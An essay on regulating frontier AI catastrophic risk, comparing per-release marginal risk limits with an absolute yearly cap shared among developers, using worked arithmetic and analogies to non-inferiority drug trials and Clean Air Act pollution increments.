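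Campos and colleagues pair each level of ability with a required level of safeguards. The simple model of yearly risk shows how this works if it includes safeguards:

added risk per year = N × s × Δp × c

N is the number of attempts, s is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, Δp is the increase in the chance of success, and c is the chance that a success leads to a catastrophe. If a company has fixed the limit and measured Δp, the formula gives the largest s it can allow. A company that cannot keep s that low has to pause development until it can.

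Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerance as a budget that developers divide among different abilities, for example by allowing more cyber risk in exchange for better coding. If every developer has its own budget, the total risk depends on how many developers there are. If the risks are independent, five developers that each use a full 1% yearly budget create a 4.9% chance of at least one disaster a year, and twenty create an 18% chance. Risks also add up this way when nuclear limits apply to each reactor. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a compilation on LessWrong, lists an American limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. A hundred reactors at that limit would have about a 1% chance of at least one such accident each year.

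Raman and colleagues write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could excuse a developer from trying to avoid them. But a model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons only if it is substantially more useful than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. This is a marginal test with a pre-AI baseline, so new models don't move the baseline, but the test sets no limit on total risk. They also sketch numerical thresholds but leave the percentages blank. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution until better estimates exist.

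*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed attempt at a figure, for cybercrime. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year (interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), then adds up, over several kinds of attack, how much more harm attackers would do with a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year.

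Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. If the $500 billion were $100 billion, the permitted access would be about 7.5%. They took the $1 billion from California's law, where it refers to a single incident, and compared it with a yearly total. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any number. They recommend triggering cyber safeguards when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget, which GPT-5.5 did in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

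AI companies have published few numbers for their risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of cyberattacks, and that xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If Magic measured each model only against the previous one, ten releases that each cut costs by 21% would together cut them more than tenfold without any single release reaching the threshold. xAI's definition covers only severity, and a risk threshold also needs a probability. Most other thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considers too imprecise to enforce consistently.

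### What other industries hold still

Ziosi and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. In most mature safety-critical industries, engineers know what the product is for and where people will use it, so they can estimate the risk before and after safeguards, against a stable baseline, and compare it with criteria set in advance. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose AI model, because customers adapt it and combine it with other software. The developers' baselines also keep shifting. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring how risk accumulates across the industry as an unsolved problem.

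A cap can reveal accumulating risk only if its own baseline is fixed. For example, a $1 billion cap on damage from all cybercrime would be useless, because criminals caused far more damage than that before they had AI. The cap has to limit the damage that AI adds.

Koessler and colleagues similarly would usually limit the increase in risks that existed before AI, not the total. They would state the limit in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems. If it excludes them, the limit caps all the risk that AI adds. If it includes them, the limit covers only the risk added beyond existing systems, and it starts again with each release.

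### A cap beside a marginal test

A regulator could apply both tests. Let R be the yearly risk that existing AI models add to a world without AI, and let Δ be the further risk from a new release. With a marginal limit m and a cap C, the release has to satisfy two conditions:

- Δ ≤ m
- R + Δ ≤ C

The largest addition allowed is therefore the smaller of m, the marginal limit, and C − R, the room left under the cap. Once earlier releases have left less room than m, the cap can rule out an addition that the marginal limit would allow.

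Suppose the cap is 100 in a million a year (1 in 10,000) and the marginal limit is 30 in a million. All risks in the table are in millionths per year.

| Proposed release | Adds | Total if released | Marginal limit (30) | Cap (100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | passes | passes | released |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | fails | passes | stopped |
| 3 | 25 | 45 | passes | passes | released |
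| 4 | 28 | 73 | passes | passes | released |
| 5 | 22 | 95 | passes | passes | released |
| 6 | 10 | 105 | passes | fails | stopped |

The sixth release adds the least risk but still fails, as a late release did in the earlier example where each model multiplied the success rate by 1.25. The marginal limit is useful because it stops one developer from using up much of the space left under the cap at once, as the second would have done. If the regulator gives each developer a fixed share of the cap, that also prevents this, so the marginal test matters less.

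The room left under the cap can also change between releases. Withdrawing a closed model or stockpiling vaccines would free some of it, and a new jailbreak would use some up. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn, so it takes up its share until defences improve. No developer can track the total risk alone, because it depends on competitors' models and safeguards.

### Dividing one in 10,000

The cap of 1 in 10,000 has to be shared between developers. Suppose five developers each add a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. Together they use the whole cap, so a sixth could not release an equally safe model without exceeding it.

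Under a first-come rule, the whole burden of the cap falls on the sixth company, which can't release its model even though it is no riskier than the five already on sale. Developers who expect such a rule have a reason to release early, possibly before they have finished their safeguards. The rule also rewards the first companies for using as much of the cap as they are allowed, because any share they leave unused goes to competitors.

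With equal shares, each of the six may add 1 in 60,000. The first five have to cut their risk by a sixth, for example by tightening filters or restricting access. If ten companies shared the cap, each could add only 1 in 100,000, and the first five would have to halve their risk. Each newcomer shrinks everyone else's share, so no company can be sure that its present safeguards will be enough next year. A company might also split itself in two to claim two shares.

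Dividing a cap equally works only if every developer can cut its risk. If two of the first five have released open-weight models, they can't reduce the risk from those models, so they keep 40 in a million between them. The other three and the newcomer have to share the remaining 60. Each gets 15, so the three developers of closed models must cut their risk by a quarter. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to set aside room under the cap for newcomers before they publish a model's weights.

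Tradable shares let the newcomer buy room from whoever can reduce risk most cheaply. Suppose that removing one millionth of yearly risk costs the five developers $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $6 million and $7 million. Under equal shares, each cuts 3.3 millionths, at a total cost of about $67 million. With trading, the first developer can make the entire cut of 16.7 millionths for about $17 million and sell the room to the newcomer. The price would fall between that cost and about $33 million, which is what the second developer would need to cover its own costs.

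| Rule | Who pays for the sixth company's entry | Total cost of the cuts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come | The sixth company, which stays out | None | A race to release early |
| Equal shares | The first five | About $67 million | Open-weight developers can't cut |
| Tradable shares | The sixth company, which buys room | About $17 million | Sellers profit from underestimating their risk |

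Trading is the cheapest way to let the sixth company in, but whether it is fair depends on how the regulator first distributed the shares. If the regulator gave them to the first five companies for nothing, the newcomer pays a competitor for something the competitor got free. If the regulator auctioned them, every developer paid and the public received the money. The next section describes American air-quality permits, a system in which polluters share the room under a working cap.

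Trading also depends most on accurate measurement. If the first developer claims to have cut its risk but hasn't, it still sells the allowance it claims to have freed, and the total risk rises to about 117 in a million, or 1 in 8,600. Nobody would notice, because a risk this small almost never causes an accident.

The same choice arises between kinds of harm. The US aerospace industry used to limit the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that it replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one. One AI cap for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control would be similarly flexible, but a company could then use nearly all of it on whichever danger was hardest to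 assess.

### The case against marginal reasoning

Some critics reject marginal reasoning altogether. If a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and it learned that another laboratory was equally careless, most people would not think this made the first laboratory's conduct acceptable. The fact that others do the same thing is sometimes a good excuse, but rarely for endangering other people's lives.

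A properly calculated marginal risk supports the critics here. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21.4% chance between them, so each adds 10 percentage points to the risk from the other. A developer can use the other laboratory as an excuse only if it compares its own risk with that laboratory's instead of calculating how much risk it adds.

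Marginal reasoning fails more seriously when any one developer can cause the harm alone, as in the earlier example of three developers who each have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the original version, the first developer to build a dangerous system also has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is then 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points.

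A cap avoids this problem because it applies to the total of 89.3%, but dividing the cap among developers raises the same problem. Under a first-come rule, the first developer would use 72 percentage points of the room under the cap and the third only 2.9. The Shapley value, a method from economics, averages each developer's contribution over every possible order. It gives each developer 29.8 points, and these shares add up to the total.

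In the division example, the risks are small enough to add, since five independent risks of 1 in 50,000 give a combined risk within a hundredth of a percent of 1 in 10,000. But the risks may not be independent. Developers use similar technology, so if one company's system is unsafe, the others' probably are too, and the chance of at least one disaster is lower than the sum. Misuse risks overlap even more, because five equally capable models may mostly help the same attackers. Adding the five shares would then overstate the total risk and make the cap stricter than intended. Adding can also understate the total, because it leaves out attackers who combine models and companies that take more risks because they are racing.

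A developer can get around a limit per release by taking smaller steps, so the critics also consider a limit per month. That would work for one company, but if ten companies may each add one percentage point a month, the total can still rise by ten points a month.

Their last objection is that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. If every developer takes the others' recklessness as given, none has a reason to negotiate an agreement to reduce it. Koessler and colleagues have a related worry about including competitors' expected future models in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

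Defenders reply that people who work at AI companies don't usually justify it by saying they add little marginal risk, but because they think their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome. That may be true, but critics object to the use of marginal risk in company policies and regulation, where it can permit a release whatever the staff believe. A cap answers much of this criticism and still allows marginal measurements, as long as the marginal test can't overrule the cap.

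### Whether anyone can tell that a cap has been met

The main objection to caps is that nobody can measure risks this small. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Campos and colleagues calculate that aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. But 20,000 airliners that each fly ten hours a day log a billion hours in about 14 years. AI developers have no comparable operating record.

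They have to multiply estimates instead. If each of the four terms in N × s × Δp × c could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. An estimate of 1 in 50,000 would be compatible with anything from about 1 in 5,600 to 1 in 450,000. At the upper end, one developer would exceed the whole cap of 1 in 10,000. Raman and colleagues likewise expect estimates for rare catastrophes to span a range too broad to show clearly whether a model is above or below a threshold.

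Using the cap only to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advise, doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose there are no safeguards, people make five serious attempts a year to build a weapon, and success at a test task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. A developer whose share of the cap is a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe a year could then raise the success rate at the task by 0.4 percentage points. If the chance that success leads to a catastrophe is really 1 in 10,000, the developer could raise the rate by 4 points.

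If the starting rate is 2%, a trial would need about 21,000 people in each group to detect the smaller increase and about 370 to detect the larger. Nobody knows which of the two chances is closer to the truth, so the threshold depends on whose guess the company adopts. After that, other companies' releases don't change the threshold unless the company's share changes.

Breaking the problem into steps may not improve the estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guesses that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the yearly risk from a model would work better than asking them about each step of an attack and combining the answers. But separate steps make the result harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the steps to different assessors, none of whom estimates the total, because a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason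 to produce low figures. Tradable shares would strengthen that reason, since every millionth of risk a company left out of its estimate would be worth money.

Verbal ratings, like those in Anthropic's Risk Reports, avoid false precision, but a regulator can't add "low" to "very low" and compare the sum with a cap. A regulator could instead count the upper end of each developer's estimated range against the cap, which would give developers a reason to narrow their ranges. But with ninefold uncertainty, that rule would stop all five developers in the example. The regulator would have to choose a point between the middle and the upper end, and that choice could matter more than the size of the cap.

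It therefore matters who makes these judgements. Campos and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should set the limits. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Involving both is also practical, because neither has good figures for all four terms in the formula. Companies know what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, while governments have intelligence about how many people might attempt an attack and how vulnerable the targets are.

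## Drug trials and air-quality permits: two older anchored systems

No government has yet enforced a fixed baseline or an absolute cap on AI, so most of the drawbacks described so far are predictions. Drug and air-pollution regulators have used similar anchors for decades and have a record of the drawbacks. When companies test each new drug against the previous one, quality can fall in small steps, and regulators try to prevent this by tying the comparison to a placebo. A US programme for areas with clean air fixes a starting level of pollution and limits how much all new sources together can raise it.

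### Showing that a drug is not much worse

When a good treatment for a deadly disease exists, doctors can't ethically give half the patients in a trial a placebo. A company with a new drug therefore often compares it with the existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, the company only has to show that the new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, called the margin.

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the test. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the existing drug's success rate minus the new drug's is below the margin. Suppose the existing drug cures 70% of patients and the new one 68%, with an interval for the difference from −2 to +6 points. The new drug passes with a margin of 10 points and fails with a margin of 5.

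The test works like a rule that the upper end of an AI uplift estimate must fall below a limit. A small trial usually fails the test, so the company has a reason to recruit enough people.

A carelessly run non-inferiority trial still favors the company, because patients who skip their pills make two different drugs look alike. In an ordinary trial, skipped pills hurt the company by making a good drug look useless. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A trial comparing two AI models has the same weakness, since participants who barely use either model will make the new one look harmless.

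### Biocreep

Drug researchers call baseline drift "biocreep." Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time.

Suppose that 50% of patients recover with a placebo and 70% with drug A, an advantage of 20 points. Four new drugs follow, each 5 points worse than the one before. For the table, also suppose that trials measure every rate exactly and that a drug passes if its loss is smaller than the margin.

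| Drug | Recovery rate | Advantage over placebo | Margin of 10 points, against the previous drug | Margin of 10 points, against drug A | Margin of half the comparator's advantage, against the last drug to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 65% | 15 | passes | passes | passes |
| C | 60% | 10 | passes | fails | passes |
| D | 55% | 5 | passes | fails | fails |
| E | 50% | 0 | passes | fails | fails |

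If the margin stays constant and each drug is compared with the previous one, drug E passes although it works no better than a placebo. Keeping the comparator fixed stops the decline at drug B. Setting each margin at half of the comparator's own advantage slows the decline but doesn't fully prevent it. If each drug kept just over half of the previous one's advantage, that advantage would fall from 20 points to about 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

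Noise in real trials makes the full slide less likely. Suppose each trial uses a 10-point margin and is large enough to give a drug as good as its comparator a 90% chance of passing. A drug that is 5 points worse then passes about 37% of the time, and four such drugs in a row all pass about 2% of the time. Two drugs that are each 10 points worse would also use up the whole advantage. Each has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so both pass about once in 1,600 attempts. If patients switching treatments raises that chance to 10%, both pass once in 100.

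Larger trials don't solve the problem. With four times as many patients, the drug that is 5 points worse passes 90% of the time, and all four pass about 66% of the time. The trials would be working correctly, because a loss of 5 points is within the margin.

*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the process with a simulated series of four trials, in which the new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. It compares trials in which everybody takes the assigned treatment with trials in which 90%, 80% or 70% do. The simulation assumes that each new treatment is worse than the last. In practice, some new drugs are better than their comparators, which raises the standard for the next trial.

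There is less evidence on how often biocreep happens. Beryl and Vach tried to estimate the true effects of new drugs from non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a longer observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin doesn't protect treatment effects from degrading on average. It also notes that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of huge trials. But biocreep requires drugs to replace one another in a chain, and an average over many trials can't show whether that happened.

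*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about coronary stents and heart valves, where manufacturers may test each generation only against the last. Many of the trials allowed a relative margin above 1.5, so the new product's rate of bad outcomes could be more than one and a half times the comparator's. If four products in a row each used up a margin of 1.5, the rate would rise about fivefold. In some of the trials, the new product also had no clear benefit to offset the loss. *A victim of its own progress* describes a similar risk in migraine prevention, where regulators have approved several drugs of the same class with similar effects.

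### What it takes to keep the placebo in view

The most direct anchor is a placebo group in the same trial as the two drugs, like the no-AI group in the three-group AI trials. *Through the looking glass* reports that European regulators recommend this wherever possible, but that it is often ethically unacceptable. The old clot-dissolving drug streptokinase lowered the death rate after a heart attack by about 2.6 percentage points, so giving 3,000 patients a placebo instead would lead to about 78 more deaths.

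The FDA follows international guidance under which a placebo is generally inappropriate if an available treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. If patients risk only discomfort, researchers can usually ask them to go without treatment, as long as they understand the alternatives and nobody pressures them. Researchers can also keep a placebo group in some serious diseases by adding either the new drug or a placebo to everyone's existing treatment, or by recruiting patients who can't tolerate that treatment.

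Taking AI tools away from users for a few weeks harms them much less than giving heart attack patients a placebo. The obstacles in METR's developer trials were cost and unwillingness, so a no-AI group is easier to defend ethically than a placebo group, though it may be harder to fill.

When a placebo group is impossible, the FDA ties the margin to old placebo trials. It starts with M1, the whole effect that the existing drug should have in the new trial. To be cautious, the company usually sets M1 at the lower end of the confidence interval from the old trials. If the new drug is worse than the existing one by less than M1, it is probably better than a placebo. That is rarely good enough for a serious disease, so the FDA also asks for a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of effect that would be clinically acceptable.

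For reteplase, another clot-dissolving drug, the calculation went as follows:

- Trials of streptokinase against placebo gave an average reduction of 2.6 points in the death rate, with a lower bound of 2.1 points. M1 was therefore 2.1.
- The FDA decided that a new drug should not lose more than half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05.
- A trial against streptokinase ruled out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate, and the FDA approved reteplase.

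The FDA is strict about M1 and more flexible about M2. If a company aimed to keep 50% of the existing drug's effect and could show only 48%, the FDA might still accept the result, but it would rarely accept a trial that failed to rule out M1. An AI regulator could similarly be strict about the total uplift since the anchor date and more lenient about how much one release contributes.

EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, objected to M2 in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft. It argued that meeting M1 should be enough, because that shows what a placebo-controlled trial would show. It also called the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and often poorly understood. The FDA kept M2 in the final version. EFSPI was right that M2 is a judgement, but with M1 alone a drug could lose nearly all of a life-saving treatment's benefit and still pass.

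Smaller margins also require much larger trials. Suppose that 10% of patients die with either drug. By the standard formula, a company that wants an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 2.1 points needs about 3,200 patients in each group. It needs about 12,800 to rule out a loss of 1.05 points, which preserves half the benefit, and about 51,200 to preserve three-quarters. The FDA acknowledges that it usually accepts preserving half the benefit in heart trials at least partly because stricter margins would make trials impractically large.

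This burden can grow for later companies. When the FDA considered tenecteplase, a newer clot-dissolving drug, it compared the drug with alteplase, which cuts the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk with a placebo. Keeping half of that benefit means a risk of at most 0.89 times the placebo risk, so tenecteplase's death rate could be up to 0.89 ÷ 0.78, or 1.14, times that of alteplase. The trial ruled out a ratio above 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

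Suppose the next company compared its drug with tenecteplase and used the same margin of 1.14. If tenecteplase had only just met the requirement, the next drug's risk could be 0.89 × 1.14, or about 1.01 times the risk with a placebo, so a drug with no benefit could pass. To keep half of tenecteplase's smaller benefit, the company would need a margin of about 1.06, which takes nearly five times as many patients. Comparing the drug with alteplase would be better, because the placebo evidence for alteplase is stronger. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that margins for migraine drugs depend at least in part on the comparator's own placebo trials.

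### Old evidence goes out of date

Tying a margin to old trials only works if the existing drug still has the effect it had then, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure in trials where patients also took older medicines. Doctors now prescribe other drugs alongside them, and the FDA doesn't know whether ACE inhibitors still add as much. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* uses the term "placebo creep" when a drug's advantage over placebo shrinks over time. PhRMA, the American drug industry's lobby group, objected to the FDA's draft partly for this reason. It argued that a fixed M1 may not reflect how well a product really works, the trade publication Pink Sheet reported.

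For heart attack drugs, it helped to change how the FDA measured the effect. The death rate in the placebo groups of streptokinase trials had been falling, so even if the drug still prevented the same share of deaths, it lowered the death rate by fewer percentage points. For later drugs, including tenecteplase, the FDA used the ratio of death rates, which seemed more stable. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug always cuts failures by a quarter, which is 20 points when 80% of untreated patients fail but only 5 points when 20% do. A company that kept the 20-point margin from the first situation could get a useless drug approved in the second.

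Measuring AI against the tools of a past year requires a similar assumption. A regulator could assume that a novice's success rate from 2021 still holds, or that the ratio between success with and without some early model does, and the two assumptions could give different answers today. The FDA can check such assumptions against placebo trials from several periods, but an AI regulator has no comparable set of trials.

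If no assumption is safe, the FDA may not accept a non-inferiority trial. The company then has to find another design, such as adding its drug to existing treatment or testing whether it is better than the old drug. A good drug can face this burden merely because the old evidence is poor.

The comparison with AI has limits. Drug trials can measure deaths or recoveries directly, whereas uplift trials measure steps towards a harm that researchers hope never happens. Biocreep also harms only the patients who take the weaker drug, and if drug E turns out to be useless, regulators can withdraw it and doctors can return to drug A. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, switching most users to a safer one doesn't protect the public from the few who keep the dangerous one.

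### A fixed allowance for dirtier air

The US Clean Air Act sets national limits on common pollutants, but those limits alone would let clean air get dirtier until it only just met them. Since the 1970s, a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration has restricted this. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*, the programme applies to large new plants, and to large changes at existing ones, in areas that meet the national standard or that regulators have been unable to classify.

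In law, the programme combines a dated snapshot with a cap. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2006) explains its three parts. The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant in an area when the first company submits a complete permit application. The increment is the most that the concentration may rise above the baseline. The ceiling is the baseline plus the increment, or the national standard if that is lower.

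PM10 is particles no more than 10 microns across. In a Class II area, the category that covers most clean places, the PM10 increment for a 24-hour average is 30 micrograms per cubic metre, and the national standard is 150. If the baseline is 60, the ceiling is 90. If the baseline is 135, the national standard limits the ceiling to 150, so only 15 of the 30 micrograms are available.

Suppose that the baseline is 60 and that growth in the area happens in this order:

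| Change after the baseline date | Adds | Increment used | Increment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new plant | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| State lets an existing plant emit more | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| More traffic and small businesses | 4 | 24 | 6 |
| Second new plant applies | 12 | would be 36 | none |

The second plant is as clean as the first but can't get a permit as designed. Its owner can install better controls to cut its contribution to 6, build somewhere else, or persuade the owner of an existing plant to reduce its emissions. The sixth company under a first-come rule for an AI cap is in the same position, except that the company has more options.

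One change can use up most of an allowance. Stensvaag describes a 2001 decision in which the EPA approved looser limits for a fibreglass insulation factory, although it projected that the factory would take 23.5 of the 30 micrograms at the worst-affected spot, leaving 6.5 for everyone else. In a 1981 case, a similar decision for one site used 82% of the 24-hour increment for its pollutant. The law doesn't require the authorities to give the first applicant the whole increment, and they can reserve some for later growth.

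### What later applicants have to show

The first applicant in an area only has to show that its own emissions fit within the increment, but each later one must also work out how much of the increment is left. John Quarles, a former acting head of the EPA, warned in 1979 that this bookkeeping "may become overwhelming" as plants accumulate (quoted in Stensvaag). A plant uses a different amount of the increment at each place its smoke reaches, so a new applicant has to consult the calculations for every earlier plant nearby. Smaller plants may not need a permit under the programme, and some of their emissions are not on public record, so the applicant may have to gather that data itself.

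Pollution from traffic also counts toward the increment. The EPA suggests that applicants use state data on miles driven to estimate how much nitrogen dioxide vehicles have added since the baseline date. A later applicant can reuse a nearby company's traffic analysis if it covers the same area and is less than a year old. In Alaska, the EPA accepted that the state might permit a small new plant even though the increment was already exceeded, and expected the state to correct the problem afterwards.

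Later applicants have these duties as well as the programme's ordinary requirements. South Carolina's regulator, DHEC, lists those requirements as the best available control technology, an air-quality analysis that includes other sources' increases and decreases in emissions, an analysis of additional impacts and an opportunity for public involvement.

The first applicant has a different burden. Under the Clean Air Act, an application should normally include a year of continuous air measurements, and an appeals court in 1979 described measuring the existing pollution as the first applicant's task. In 1996 the EPA wrote that this takes considerable resources and often delays applications, and that local permitting authorities frequently agreed it was an unnecessary burden where the data did not matter to the analysis. The EPA proposed to let them waive the requirement more freely, but the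 proposal apparently went no further. Some applicants were already exempt, for example if their plant would add less than 10 micrograms of PM10 over 24 hours.

These accounts come from officials and lawyers, who describe the kinds of burden but don't measure the total. To do that, a researcher would have to count the plants that companies moved, shrank or abandoned because earlier plants had used the increment, and separate them from plants that failed for other reasons. Quarles was making a prediction, and better computer models may have since made the bookkeeping easier.

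Some regulators track increment use themselves. The *PSD Increment Consumption Status Report* (2008) from San Francisco's Bay Area Air Quality Management District describes a rule that requires the agency to review the status of the increment for each relevant pollutant every year. A public record of this kind saves each applicant from working out from scratch how much of the increment has been used.

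### A baseline that nobody measures

Stensvaag's main finding is that regulators rarely measure the baseline. Instead, the EPA keeps an inventory of emissions, decides which existed at the baseline date and which came later, and uses a computer model to estimate how much the later ones raise pollutant concentrations.

In one of his examples, an older plant with a newly loosened limit emits 15 extra tons of PM10 a year, a new plant emits 60 and smaller sources emit 25. The modeled increases in the yearly average are 2, 7 and 3 micrograms, or 12 in total. The increment for a yearly average is 17, so 5 micrograms remain. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the air started at 20 micrograms or 25. When Florida tried to use a measured baseline, the EPA told the state in 1983 that its method did not follow EPA policy.

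The EPA had reasons for not relying on air measurements. Pollution in clean places varies a lot from day to day, and there were few monitors there. Instruments also can't detect emissions from a plant that hasn't been built, or separate pollution that counts against the increment from pollution that the law exempts. Stensvaag accepts much of this but points out that regulators check the national standards by measuring the air, despite similar difficulties. He concludes that the authorities have run the programme to maximise industrial growth and to avoid setting numerical baselines or ceilings.

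The exemptions can also raise the ceiling. Stensvaag gives the example of an area with a yearly baseline of 20 micrograms and an increment of 17, which sets the ceiling at 37. Three years later the concentration is 30. If all 10 added micrograms counted against the increment, 7 would remain. If 6 of them come from exempt sources, such as temporary construction work, only 4 count and 13 remain. The ceiling is then effectively 43, so people in the area may breathe air with 6 micrograms more than the original ceiling allowed.

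Regulators can move the baseline date by redrawing boundaries, without changing the law or the size of the increment. In a hypothetical example from Stensvaag, a first permit application in 1995 sets the date for all of Tennessee, and a second plant applies elsewhere in the state in 1999. In 2004 the state divides itself into smaller areas, and the date for the second plant's area becomes 1999. Any pollution that traffic and small businesses added there between 1995 and 1999 then becomes part of the baseline.

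Companies have disputed the arithmetic too. According to a memo in the EPA's archive, some proposed comparing the highest concentration that the old emissions caused at each place with the highest that current emissions cause there. The EPA insisted on calculating the change for each period and taking the largest change. Suppose that on a still day the old emissions produce 50 micrograms and today's produce 60, while on a windy day the figures are 20 and 45. The companies' method compares 60 with 50 and gives a rise of 10. The EPA's method gives the windy day's rise of 25, which is most of a 30-microgram increment.

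AI companies that name a baseline year could likewise argue about exemptions or methods while the year stayed the same. A regulator who added up the estimated contribution of each new model would avoid measuring total risk, as the EPA avoids measuring the baseline, but errors in the estimates would also add up.

The choice of year matters as well, because a later date puts more existing pollution in the baseline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Major Source Baseline Date* gives the date after which construction of large plants counts against the increment. It is 6 January 1975 for PM10 and sulphur dioxide, 8 February 1988 for nitrogen dioxide, and 20 October 2010 for PM2.5, the finest particles. When the EPA added an increment for PM2.5 in 2010, decades of earlier industrial growth were already part of the starting level.

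### Where the comparison with AI fails

Regulators can measure an air pollutant, though Stensvaag complains that they choose not to. A state that doubted its air-quality model could install monitors and check the result. But no instrument can measure the yearly chance that an AI model helps somebody cause a pandemic.

The authorities can also reduce pollution. Under Washington Administrative Code rules, if pollution exceeds an increment, the state must revise its air-quality plan to correct the violation, which can mean tighter limits on existing plants. Particles leave the air within days or weeks of a plant's closure, so the authorities can free up the part of the increment that earlier companies used. Withdrawing a closed AI model has the same effect, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight one.

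A company that applies late can build its plant in a cleaner county, since each area has its own increment. Late AI developers don't have this option, because models are available almost everywhere. An AI regulator that copied the permit programme would therefore have to divide a single allowance for the whole world, and be much more careful than the EPA was about letting one early applicant take 23.5 of the 30.
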